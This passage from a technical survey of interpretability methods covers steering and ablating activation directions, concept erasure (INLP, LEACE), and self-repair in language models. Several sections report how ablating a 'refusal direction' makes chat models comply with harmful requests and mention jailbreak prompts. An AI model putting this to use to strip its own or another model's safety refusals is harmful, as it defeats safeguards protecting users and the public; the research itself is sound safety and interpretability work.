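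For safety refusal, they subtracted activations on harmless prompts from activations on harmful ones, using 200 contrastive examples. For general refusal, they paired 200 refusing answers with agreeable answers to the same harmless questions and compared the activations at the last token of each answer. They then extracted 1, 2, 3 or 5 directions from each set of differences with three standard methods. One method, K-means, groups similar differences and averages each group. With a single group, this is the ordinary difference in means.

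With several directions, ablation has to remove everything in the space that they span. Wang and colleagues stacked the directions as the rows of a matrix $V$ and computed

$$h' = (I - P)\,h, \qquad P = V^\top (V V^\top)^{\dagger}\, V$$

where $I$ leaves a vector unchanged, $P$ picks out the part of $h$ that lies in that space, and $\dagger$ marks a generalized inverse. With one unit vector, this reduces to ordinary directional ablation. For addition, they tuned the layer and the strength of each direction on a validation set. They ablated across the middle third of the layers.

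The addition test used 50 harmless questions, and the ablation test used four sets of 50 prompts:

- harmful requests alone
- harmful requests with an instruction to refuse harmful requests
- harmful requests with an instruction to refuse everything
- harmless requests with an instruction to refuse everything.

A judge model checked each reply for refusal and coherence. An ablation counted as successful only if the reply was coherent and was not a refusal.

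One safety direction was enough to induce refusal on harmless questions, and adding more directions had little further effect. Ablating it also suppressed refusal of harmful requests, whether or not the prompt told the model to refuse them. But ablation had little effect when the prompt told the model to refuse everything. So the direction is sufficient for refusal and necessary for refusing harmful requests, but not for following an instruction to refuse everything. This fits the OR example, with harm as one route to refusal and an explicit instruction as another.

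The third set of prompts is the most informative because it combines harmful requests with an instruction to refuse everything, which should activate both routes. The two routes would then be *redundant pathways*, meaning routes that are all active before any intervention and can each produce the behavior alone. The requests in the fourth set are harmless, so the safety direction probably contributed little to begin with. If so, removing it would have no effect even without redundancy.

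The directions that Wang and colleagues built specifically for general refusal did no better under ablation. Llama kept refusing in all four settings, even after they removed five dimensions. In Qwen, ablation changed the refusals but also made many replies incoherent, particularly with three or five dimensions. If they had counted only refusals, the Qwen result might have looked like evidence of necessity.

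They conclude that general refusal has a richer geometry than safety refusal and occupies more than five dimensions. That could be right, but their vectors come from the end of answers that already contain a refusal. Such vectors may represent the text of a refusal more than whatever leads the model to begin one, in which case removing more of them might not help. The choice of layers could also explain the failure, since Arditi has reported that ablating the safety direction matters only in a narrow range of layers, and an instruction to refuse might take effect in a different range. The general direction is not clearly sufficient either. Wang and colleagues say that control in Llama largely stopped improving after three K-means dimensions, but a score can level off well below complete control.

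*Refusal mechanisms*, an earlier, preliminary study of Llama-2-7b-chat, used 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts of the form "Tell me how to make a …", ending in words like "bomb" or "pie". It measured refusal as the model's score for "Sorry" minus its score for "Sure". Patching activations from harmful prompts into harmless ones revealed a strong signal at one token in the marker that closes the user's message. Six attention heads in layers 5 to 10 accounted for much of this signal. Patching only these heads at that token produced a weak refusal to explain how to make a pie. Doubling their contribution produced an explicit refusal.

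A reader asked whether suppressing the heads would make the model comply with harmful requests. Arditi replied that the team had tried replacing the heads' outputs with those from a harmless prompt, and had also tried ablating the heads. The model still refused strongly both times. He concluded that the heads seemed sufficient to induce refusal but not necessary, and that other pathways must also trigger it.

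But subtracting a direction taken from the same heads could suppress refusal. The team computed this direction by averaging the difference between each head's outputs on harmful and harmless prompts, and adding it at that position induced refusal. One explanation is that several parts of the model write the same signal. Ablating six heads removes only what those heads write, whereas subtracting the direction cancels the signal whatever its source. The components that write to the direction would then be redundant, but the direction itself could still be necessary. Subtraction is not a clean test of necessity, though, because it can introduce an opposite signal. Later components might also have compensated for the missing heads, which is different from redundancy.

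In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) extracted a direction for pain from 25 open models by comparing sentences about painful situations with controls about fear, anger, bodily sensations and other topics. Adding this direction to the models' activations on neutral prompts produced expressions of discomfort and, at greater strength, of worthlessness and failure. They then removed the direction from every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream, and confirmed that the residual stream had no component along it at any layer. In 100 conversations where users insulted, rejected or similarly mistreated the model, 24 of the 25 models replied essentially as before. The exception, Gemma 2 2B Instruct, sometimes began to treat hostile messages as jokes.

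Tagliabue and colleagues point out that the unmodified models expressed no distress that an ablation could remove. The models mostly agreed with the user or explained that AI has no feelings. The result therefore does not show whether distress would depend on this direction if a prompt did elicit it, so it does not justify calling the direction sufficient but not necessary for distress.

### Necessary but not sufficient

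A direction can be necessary without being sufficient because its partner signal is missing, as in the AND example, or because it is *saturated*, meaning the model already has as much of the signal as it can use. Suppose prompts without the behavior give $(2,0)$ in the AND example instead of $(0,0)$. Adding more of $x_1$ then has no effect because only $x_2$ is missing. The fuel in Anderson and Sternberg's car example works the same way.

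Ablating a direction that the model needs for coherent text in general can stop a behavior, even though adding more of that direction produces no particular behavior. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a way to recognize such components. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds the parts of the model that deal with the person, but not the parts that do the same thing in both prompts, such as those that establish that the answer is a country. Ablation would affect both kinds. So if ablating a direction stops a behavior, but giving it the value from a closely matched prompt without the behavior does not, the direction probably has a more general role.

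Ablation may also remove a behavior by disrupting the model more generally, because zero can be an unusual value for the component along the direction. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) reports that projecting out a direction made one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produce nonsense. Any behavior would disappear in such a case, whatever the direction represents.

Harmfulness is the closest thing to a direction-level example. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) compared activations in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last of the fixed tokens that follow it. At the first position, activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, even when the model then gave the wrong response. At the second, they grouped mainly by whether the model refused. Zhao and colleagues took a harmfulness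 direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. The average cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

In one experiment to test whether the directions do different things, each request was followed by a question asking whether it could cause harm. The model was to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. On harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction moved the answer from "No" towards "Certainly", as it should if the model now judged the request harmful. Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". This complicates the idea that the refusal direction represents harm. A vector taken after the instruction seems to act closer to the decision to refuse, and the model may mention danger in its reply only to justify that decision afterwards.

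Adding the harmfulness direction also made models refuse ordinary harmless requests, but not reliably. In Llama 3, adding it at the best layer produced a refusal rate of 94%, compared with 100% for the refusal direction. In the other two models, it was much less effective than the refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues speculate that models base their refusals on harmfulness, but that this signal may not always be enough to cause a refusal.

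Several of their other results support this. Some harmful requests that the models accepted still had activations on the harmful side, as did some jailbreak prompts (prompts designed to get around safety training). When they trained models to comply with harmful requests, the models stopped refusing, but harmfulness at the first position hardly changed. The fixed tokens after the instruction also seem to matter. Without them, refusal of harmful requests fell from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3, from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2 and from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2. These tokens could be one of the missing conditions for refusal, if the model uses them to turn a representation of harmfulness into a refusal.

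The weak results in Qwen2 and Llama 2 have other possible explanations. Zhao and colleagues added the vector at its natural length, and as in the example with the sum, a stronger addition might have succeeded. They also found that harmfulness directions differ considerably between categories of harm, and that a direction from the same category worked best. An average over many categories may therefore capture the signal poorly.

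The case for necessity is weaker still. In their main experiments, Zhao and colleagues added or subtracted the harmfulness direction, but did not ablate it on harmful requests and count the remaining refusals. Subtracting it did change the model's answer about whether a request could cause harm, but that is a different behavior from refusal. They also found that the model refused some harmless requests with alarming words, such as a question about how to "strangle options" to make money, even though the activations on these requests were on the harmless side. So the harmfulness signal cannot be necessary for refusal in general, though it may be necessary for refusing requests that are actually harmful.

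Activation addition also works better for some kinds of behavior than others. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) computed difference-in-means vectors for 50 behaviors and added each at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. A judge model scored the replies from 0 to 100. For personality traits, addition averaged 90.8, slightly better than the 87.9 from describing the trait in the prompt. For public figures such as Marie Curie, addition scored only 51.4, while prompting scored 89.1. Bas and Novak suggest that adding a vector can shift a disposition but is less effective at supplying knowledge that is not already active. If so, a direction for "speak as Marie Curie" might work only when facts about her life are also active.

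Raising the strength did not solve the problem. For most behaviors, the trait score rose at first and then fell, while coherence declined throughout. Bas and Novak also describe earlier work by Tan and colleagues (2024), who found many behaviors that they could not steer at any layer or strength, and some where the vector had the reverse effect. Because Bas and Novak tested only addition and not ablation, their results don't show whether the vectors that failed were necessary for anything or were simply bad vectors.

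Clear examples of necessity without sufficiency are hard to find among concept directions, because neither the harmfulness case nor the work on behaviors that resist steering includes an ablation test. Such directions may not be rare in models, though, since the methods used to find directions can miss them. A difference in means cancels any signal that is equally strong in both sets of prompts, as a saturated signal would be. Researchers who then choose among candidates by whether adding them produces the behavior, as Arditi and colleagues did, discard any that are necessary but not sufficient.

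## Does ablating a direction remove the concept?

A necessity test can show that a model needs a concept only if the ablation removes the concept. Directional ablation does not guarantee this, because it sets the component along one vector to zero and the model may hold the same information along other vectors. It can also damage computations unrelated to the concept.

### Copies that survive

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a two-coordinate example. Let $y$ be 1 when a concept is present and 0 when it is absent, and suppose a layer stores it twice, as $h = (y, y)$. A probe that uses only the first coordinate identifies the concept perfectly. Ablating that probe's direction, $(1,0)$, leaves $h' = (0, y)$. The old probe now gives the same output for every prompt, but a new probe trained on the ablated activations recovers $y$ from the second coordinate without error.

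When two coordinates carry the same concept, ablating one only tests whether the model depends on that coordinate. If later layers use the ablated coordinate, the behavior disappears, and a researcher may conclude that the model needs the concept, even though the concept is still present in the other one. If later layers use the other coordinate, the behavior continues, and the researcher may conclude that the model doesn't need the concept, even though it relies on the surviving copy.

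A *refit check* detects the surviving copy by training a new probe on the ablated activations and testing whether it can still predict the concept. The probe has to be new because the old one fails by construction. Tagliabue and colleagues confirmed that the component along their pain direction was zero, which shows that the projection worked but not that the concept is gone.

Jiang ran the check on small networks trained on three tasks:

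- In Parity, the network reads a string of zeros and ones and reports at each step whether the number of ones so far is odd.
- In $S_3$, it tracks the order of three objects through a series of rearrangements, with six possible orders.
- In Dyck-2, it reports the current nesting depth in a string with two types of brackets.

Jiang trained 60 networks, using four random seeds per task for each of five architectures: a transformer, two versions of Mamba, and two older recurrent networks, LSTM and GRU. Mamba carries a running state from token to token instead of using attention. The networks had four layers, 128-dimensional activations and at most about 830,000 parameters.

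After Jiang ablated one probe direction, a new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of the 60 networks. For Mamba on Parity, probe accuracy went from 0.987 to 0.988. A probe for a concept with $K$ classes has up to $K-1$ independent directions, and even removing all of them didn't stop a new probe from working.

Both misleading outcomes from the example occurred. On Dyck-2, ablation lowered the networks' task accuracy by close to a third, while new probes decoded the depth as well as before. On Parity and $S_3$, it lowered task accuracy by only 0 to 4.9%, which would normally suggest that the networks made little use of the information the probe decoded.

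### Removing directions until no probe works

If one direction is not enough, researchers can keep going. Subspace erasure removes successive directions until no linear probe can read the concept, and the usual procedure is iterative nullspace projection (INLP). Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, developed it to remove information such as gender from word vectors and other representations. It works as follows:

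1. Train a linear classifier, with weight matrix $W_0$, to predict the concept from the activations.
2. Construct the projection $P_0$ that deletes everything along the rows of $W_0$. The result lies in the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors for which $W_0 x = 0$.
3. Apply $P_0$ to every activation and train a new classifier, $W_1$, on the results.
4. Delete its directions as well, and repeat until a new classifier can't beat always guessing the most common label.
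5. Combine the projections into $P = P_m \cdots P_1 P_0$ and apply $P$ whenever the concept should be absent.

For a concept with two classes, each round removes one dimension. Every new classifier finds directions perpendicular to the earlier ones, so $P$ is a single projection that removes all the directions found.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on word vectors that they had labeled male-biased or female-biased by their component along the difference between "he" and "she". A linear classifier separated the two groups with 100% accuracy at first, 54.4% after ten rounds and 49.3% after 35. Removing ten hand-picked differences instead, such as "woman" minus "man", left accuracy at 80.7%. These included the "he"–"she" difference, so a classifier could recover many of the labels without the direction that had defined them.

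Jiang applied INLP to the small networks, removing up to 100 directions, and compared this with removing random subspaces of the same dimension. The relative drop in task accuracy is the accuracy lost divided by the gap between normal accuracy and chance, so 1 means that the network was reduced to guessing. INLP caused a relative drop of between 0.78 and 0.98 in nine of the ten combinations of architecture and task for Parity and $S_3$, while removing random subspaces caused drops of at most 0.039. Networks that had seemed not to need the information mostly failed without the directions INLP removed.

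The averages for Parity also show how complete the erasure was:

| Architecture | Directions removed | New probe's accuracy afterwards (chance is 0.5) | Relative drop in task accuracy | Drop with a random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 0.656 | 0.945 | 0.001 |
| Mamba | 72 | 0.512 | 0.464 | 0.000 |
| Mamba-2 | 66 | 0.517 | 0.972 | 0.000 |
| LSTM | 100 | 0.859 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
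| GRU | 100 | 0.646 | 0.779 | 0.024 |

Jiang's objection that a single-direction result can't be interpreted if the concept survives should also apply to Jiang's own LSTM result. The LSTMs lost nearly all their ability to do the task, yet a new probe could still read parity with 86% accuracy. They clearly depend on the 100 removed directions far more than on 100 random ones, but they may have failed while the concept was still available. In seven of the ten combinations, at least some runs reached the limit of 100 directions before a probe fell to chance. The best evidence comes from Mamba-2, where the erasure was close to complete on both tasks and the relative drops were 0.97 and 0.98.

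In one of the four Mamba networks trained on Parity, removing only 23 directions with INLP brought a new probe down to 0.514, and the network still did the task as well as before. The layer may still have encoded parity in a form that linear probes can't read, although it was the last of the network's four layers, so little computation remained to decode it. Either way, parity did not have to be linearly readable at that layer for the network to do the task.

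The size of the reversal is also somewhat uncertain. An appendix to *Refit the Probe* reports that ablating a single direction on Parity caused drops of about 19% in Mamba and 32% in the transformer, which conflicts with the range of 0 to 4.9% in the main text.

Jiang also fine-tuned two pretrained models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, on Parity and Dyck-2. On Parity, removing up to 256 of their 768 dimensions caused relative drops of 0.71 and 0.89, compared with 0.024 and 0.013 for random subspaces. But only 4 of the 16 runs across both tasks fell to chance, and results varied widely between seeds. The models are small and the tasks artificial, so these experiments don't establish how often the same problem affects other cases, such as refusal in a large chat model.

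### When the ablation removes too much

Removing more directions is more likely to remove the concept, but also more likely to remove other information. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) faced this problem in *Amnesic Probing*, where they used INLP to find out which grammatical properties the language model BERT relies on to predict a hidden word from the text on both sides. They removed a property from BERT's final-layer activations and measured how often it still predicted the word correctly.

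As one control, the researchers compared each result with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. As another, they gave the correct grammatical labels back to the model and retrained its output stage. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the property can account for the damage. But labels can also improve accuracy when nothing has been removed. Adding labels to unmodified activations raised accuracy by 3–4 percentage points when the words were left visible.

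BERT normally guessed 57.0% of the hidden words correctly. Removing part-of-speech information (12 categories) lowered this to 33.3%, while removing the same number of random directions only lowered it to 54.6%. The errors were also consistent with a loss of part-of-speech information. Accuracy fell from 78.0% to 4.3% on conjunctions, but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns. In sentences that Elazar and colleagues inspected, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say".

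Probes classified whether a word began a phrase with 85.5% accuracy, but removing this information lowered BERT's accuracy by less than one percentage point. When the words were visible, probe accuracy did not correlate with a property's importance, although six properties are too few for a precise estimate.

Removing grammatical role (41 categories, such as subject and object) took 820 projections, more than the 768 dimensions of BERT's activations. BERT's accuracy fell to 4.67%, but random projections reduced it to the same figure, so the test does not show whether BERT uses grammatical role.

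*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the version with visible words, where BERT's normal accuracy is 94.1%. It compared INLP with mean projection. For each class, mean projection removes one direction, which is the average activation in that class minus the average in all the others.

| Property removed | Accuracy after INLP | After as many random projections | Accuracy after mean projection | After as many random projections |
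|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role (41 classes) | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Detailed part of speech (45 classes) | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% |

INLP used 779, 765 and 240 projections for the three properties, while mean projection used 41, 45 and 12. For grammatical role and detailed part of speech, INLP did less damage than random projections, so its large drops are not evidence that BERT needs those properties. Mean projection did more damage than its random control in every case. It also reduced probe accuracy to roughly that of guessing the most common class, so its smaller effects don't mean that it left the properties in place.

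INLP needs many rounds partly because a probe's weights don't isolate the concept. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, found that probes put some weight on other features even in a setup designed to favor learning only the concept. Each round of INLP can therefore remove some unrelated information and leave part of the concept behind.

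### Equalizing the averages

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) explains, with a proof, why far fewer projections can be enough. A linear probe can do better than making the same prediction for every prompt only if the average activation differs between classes. A probe's average score on a class equals its score on the class's average activation, so classes with the same average activation get the same average score. If the loss is convex, as it is in logistic regression, variation around that average score can't reduce the expected loss.

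In the example with $h = (y, y)$, the class averages are $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. Ablating $(1,0)$ changes them to $(0,0)$ and $(0,1)$, which still differ, so a new probe can recover $y$. Ablating the difference between the averages, which points along $(1,1)$, sends every activation to $(0,0)$, so no probe can recover $y$.

Jiang's result therefore applies to directions taken from trained probes. If a concept has two classes, ablating the difference in means does remove all linearly readable information about it, as *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* notes for refusal. But this guarantee covers only the layer, token position and prompt distribution used to compute the means. Arditi and colleagues took their refusal vector from one layer and position and ablated it at every layer and position. At other layers, the means for harmful and harmless prompts may differ along other vectors, so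 a refit check is still useful there.

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the averages equal with the smallest possible mean squared change to the activations:

$$h' = h - W^{+} P\, W\,(h - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all activations. $W$ rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, $P$ picks out the directions that correlate with the concept, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. For a concept with two classes, this simplifies to

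$$h' = h - \frac{r^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu)}{r^\top \Sigma^{-1} r}\; r$$

where $r$ is the difference in means and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, assuming that it has an inverse. Like ordinary ablation of $r$, this subtracts a multiple of $r$. But it chooses the multiple using $\Sigma^{-1} r$, which gives less weight to directions where activations vary a lot for other reasons.

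The guarantee doesn't cover all the information a model could use. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that it holds over the whole dataset but not within each group. In an example from Ravfogel and colleagues, a classifier can't recover gender from biographies overall but can from the biographies of nurses. Similarly, a classifier could fail to recover harmfulness across all prompts but succeed among questions about chemistry.

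Ablation can also leave nonlinear information about a concept intact. After the 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors, a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. Elazar and colleagues found that part of speech could become linearly readable again in later layers of BERT. When they removed it from any one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, the accuracy of probes on later layers fell by only about 6 to 13 percentage points. The later layers may have converted a nonlinear form back into a linear one, or recovered the information from BERT's special marker tokens, which the projection did not change.

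To prevent this, Belrose and colleagues erase the concept at every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They fit LEACE at the first layer, pass the erased activations to the next layer, fit LEACE again there, and repeat this through the last layer. Fitting all layers on the unmodified model could leave some of the concept behind, because each erasure changes the activations that later layers receive.

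"LEACE: Perfect linear concept erasure in closed form" erased part-of-speech information from seven LLaMA and Pythia models. In LLaMA 7B, prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random subspaces of the same dimension left it at 0.69. An earlier method that doesn't adjust for correlations between features raised the loss to 3.24, so a researcher who used only that method would have overestimated how much the model relies on part of speech.

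Even LEACE probably did some damage unrelated to part of speech. In Pythia 12B, it raised the loss from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 a model could achieve using only token frequencies. Losing part-of-speech information alone shouldn't make a model worse than that.

### Matching the size of the intervention

Removing an equal number of random dimensions can be too weak a control. Removing $k$ random dimensions out of $d$ leaves, on average, $(d-k)/d$ of a signal's squared length. When Jiang removed 100 random dimensions out of 128, about 22% remained, so a network could often still use a weakened copy of each signal. INLP, by contrast, is designed to remove one signal completely.

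Removing a random subspace this large is sometimes destructive too. On Dyck-2, removing 100 dimensions from the transformer gave a relative drop of 0.93 with INLP and 0.59 with a random subspace. With 32 dimensions, the drops were 0.83 and 0.04. Comparing INLP with random removal at several sizes therefore gives a clearer result than comparing them only at the end of the procedure.

Ablating a concept direction may also do more damage than ablating a random one simply because activations vary more along it. To control for this, Jiang chose random directions with variance within 20% of that along the probe's direction. Ablating any of these caused a relative drop of at most 0.004. But the match may sometimes have been looser. Jiang widened the range when fewer than 200 of 10,000 random candidates qualified, and most probe directions had tens of times the variance of a typical random one.

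Ablation can also fail to show that a model needs a concept when activations vary little along the concept's direction. In the pretrained Mamba on Parity, activations varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one. Ablating the probe's direction lowered accuracy by 0.02%, but such a small intervention would probably have had little effect whether or not the model needed parity. Jiang treats single-direction results as uninterpretable when the variance is less than three times that of a random direction.

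Matching the variance still doesn't match how far ablation moves the activations. The average squared change when a component becomes zero is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(h \cdot v)^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(h \cdot v) + \big(\mathbb{E}[h \cdot v]\big)^2$$

Suppose the components along $v$ and a random direction both have a standard deviation of 1, but average 10 and 0 respectively. Their variances match, but ablation by setting the components to zero typically moves the activation by about 10 along $v$ and about 1 along the random direction. Replacing each component with its average instead would make the two changes about equal.

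### Zero or a mean

Zero is often not a neutral replacement value. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* points out that typical activations can be far from the origin and that a model's usual level of a behavior is rarely "none". The paper therefore replaces the component with its average on prompts that don't elicit the behavior. Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, the recurrent model that produced nonsense under ordinary ablation, wrote coherent text with this replacement and complied with a harmful request. Only the replacement value had changed, so setting the component to zero had caused the nonsense. The paper also found, from the model's activations, that ablation was a much stronger intervention in this model than in Llama 2.

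Setting the component along $v$ to any constant removes the differences between prompts along $v$, so a refit check at that layer can't distinguish zero from a mean. Later layers may still respond differently to the two values. Suppose the component averages 10 without a behavior and 12 with it, and the behavior occurs when the component is above 10.5. Setting the component to zero stops the behavior, but moves every activation far outside the range seen on ordinary prompts. Setting it to 10 also stops the behavior, with a much smaller change.

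The overall mean, which LEACE uses, can give the wrong answer here. With equal numbers of prompts of each type, this mean is 11, so the behavior would continue on prompts that already had it and might appear on those that didn't. A researcher could therefore call the direction unnecessary even though the behavior depends on it entirely. For a necessity test, the mean over prompts without the behavior is usually a better choice.

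## How do later layers make up for what was removed?

Ablation changes the residual stream that later layers read, so what they add to it also changes. Some of these changes restore part of the lost output, which researchers call self-repair. Self-repair can make a component that normally contributes a lot look unimportant in a necessity test. Most of the evidence comes from attention heads and whole layers, but self-repair also matters for concept directions.

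### Direct and total effects

Studies of self-repair usually measure effects on a logit, the model's raw score for one possible next token. The final residual stream is the sum of everything the components have added to it. The model divides this sum by a normalization factor, then takes its inner product with a learned vector for each token. As long as the normalization factor stays fixed, every logit is a sum with one term per component. Each term is that component's *direct effect*, its contribution to the output without passing through later components.

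The *total effect* is the whole change in the logit when a researcher alters the component and lets later components respond. Suppose a head contributes 2.0 to the logit of the correct token. If nothing else changed, ablating the head would lower the logit by 2.0. If the logit falls by only 0.8, other changes have restored 1.2. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, write this as

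$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's own direct effect. In the example, the result is $-0.8 - (-2.0) = 1.2$.

The difference between a head's direct contribution to a logit and the logit's fall after ablation shows only the net effect of later layers. Those layers may repair some of the loss, but ablating the head also damages any later step that needed its output. If the head directly contributes 2.0 and the logit falls by exactly 2.0, there could have been 0.5 of repair and 0.5 of damage. If the logit falls by 3.0, the damage exceeds any repair by 1.0.

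Self-repair and redundancy can both make an ablation look harmless. In self-repair, later layers change what they compute after the ablation, whereas redundant pathways can make up for the loss without changing.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) came across self-repair in *Interpretability in the Wild* while working out how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "After John and Mary reached the shop, Mary handed some milk to". The correct next word is "John", the name that appears only once. One group of attention heads detects the repeated name, a second stops later heads from attending to it, and a third, the *name movers*, copies the remaining name to the output.

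Ablating the name movers did less damage than expected from their role, because other heads began to copy the name. *Interpretability in the Wild* calls these heads *backup name movers*, and they don't normally move the name when the regular name movers are intact. The paper also describes *negative name movers*, which lower the score of the correct name.

The team suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly sets some activations to zero, so a model trained with it might learn to compensate for missing parts. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behavior in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. Dropout is therefore not required for self-repair, though it might still have contributed in GPT-2.

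McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one that asks which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated each attention and MLP layer in turn, replacing its output at the last token with its output on other prompts from the dataset. They used 15 replacement prompts because results varied considerably from one to another. After each ablation, they measured the logit of the model's original top answer and the direct effect of each later layer.

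For most layers and prompts, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than the direct effect, even though the ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also damage later layers. In the examples that McGrath and colleagues show, attention layer 20 contributed much more after they ablated an earlier attention layer, while most other attention layers barely changed. They named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the mythical creature that grows new heads when one is cut off.

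The MLP layers compensated differently. In the intact model, late MLP layers often lowered the logit of the top answer, which McGrath and colleagues call *erasure*. When they ablated an attention layer that promoted the answer, these MLP layers lowered its logit less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two kinds of compensation together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit predicting the later compensation from the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variation across prompts, and almost all of that compensation came from reduced erasure.

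Other heads taking over the ablated layer's function explains only part of the Hydra effect. A later layer can also restore some of the answer's logit just by no longer lowering it.

GPT-2 Small has both kinds of compensation too. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied one of its negative name movers, head 7 in layer 10. If earlier layers predict a word that already appears in the text, this head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it lowers the logit of a second "love", which makes "war" more likely. This *copy suppression* accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions in ordinary web text, so the head does the same thing with or without ablation.

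Copy suppression produces self-repair automatically. When the name movers predict "John", the negative heads push "John" down. Without the name movers, the negative heads have less to suppress, so "John" loses less than the name movers' direct effect. McDougall and colleagues ablated the three main name movers and compared every later head's direct effect before and after. Two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total compensation from later heads.

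Backup heads attend less to a name when the name movers have already copied it. When the name movers are ablated, the backup heads attend to the name more and copy it themselves. McDougall and colleagues found that these heads had no large negative direct effects before the ablation, so by that measure, most of their contribution afterward can't come from no longer opposing the name.

### Repair on ordinary text

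The early studies used narrow tasks, but Rushing and Nanda tested individual heads on ordinary text from The Pile, a large training dataset, using a million tokens for most models. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text, and focused on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was highest. They found self-repair in later layers across several model families and sizes.

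Self-repair was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes later changes restored more than the head had contributed, so the correct token's logit rose after the ablation. For some heads in Pythia-410M, the head's direct effect on a token hardly predicted how much the ablation would change that token's logit. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation, and identified two mechanisms that each produce part of it.

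The first mechanism is the rescaling done by LayerNorm (or a close variant), which the model applies before computing the logits. It divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to the stream's length. A head with a large direct effect often writes a vector that points partly the same way as the rest of the stream. Removing that vector shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller factor, $S'$. This increases the effect of everything that remains on the logits, without any change in what later heads or neurons write.

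If nothing else changes, the effect on the correct token's logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

The first term is the boost to the existing logit, and the second is the head's lost contribution at the new scale. Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 2.0, and the ablation shortens the stream enough to make $S/S' = 1.05$. The first term is $0.05 \times 15 = 0.75$ and the second is $1.05 \times (-2.0) = -2.1$. The logit therefore falls by 1.35 instead of 2.0, so rescaling alone restores 0.65. A small change in scale matters because it multiplies the whole logit, which is usually much larger than any one head's contribution.

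When Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of one head in Pythia-160M with its output on other text, $S/S'$ was above 1 on 90.66% of the selected tokens. It was above 1 on all of them when they used zeros instead. For another head in the last layer, where only rescaling can cause repair, zeroing the output sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been promoting that token.

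Across many layers, rescaling restored around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. The repair on a single token could be much larger than the direct effect, so Rushing and Nanda limited each token's value to between 0 and 100% before averaging. They say the 30% may partly reflect how often the repair exceeded the direct effect, rather than a typical amount of repair.

In this formula, the final rescaling multiplies every token's logit by the same factor, so it can't change which token scores highest. It can hide some of an ablation's effect on logits or probabilities, but if the ablation has made "Sure" score higher than "Sorry", it won't reverse the order. Normalization within earlier layers is different because it changes the inputs to their computations.

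The second mechanism is *anti-erasure*, the reduced opposition that McGrath and colleagues saw in MLP layers. Rushing and Nanda traced much of it to small numbers of neurons. Suppose a head adds 2.0 to a token's logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 1.2, for a net contribution of 0.8. Ablating the head removes the 2.0 and also the neuron's $-1.2$, which the head's output had triggered. The logit falls by 0.8 and the formula gives 1.2 of self-repair, the same numbers as in the first example.

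The last MLP layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, and the one that compensated most restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases tested. But different neurons compensated on different prompts. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of tokens. Many other neurons also changed slightly in both directions, so the largest contributors don't fully explain the compensation.

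Rushing and Nanda also offer a speculative explanation for backup heads, the *iterative inference hypothesis*. Several heads may be able to do the same task. The first to do it writes a signal that the task is complete, so the others do less. If a researcher ablates the first head, the signal is missing and a later head does the task. As evidence, they found that some heads contributed less when their own output was added to their input. They also saw GPT-2's "backup" name movers copying names in ordinary text, without an ablation. However, later layers didn't seem to make up for the removal of some basic kinds of head, such as those that attend to the previous token.

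### Measuring ablations as doses

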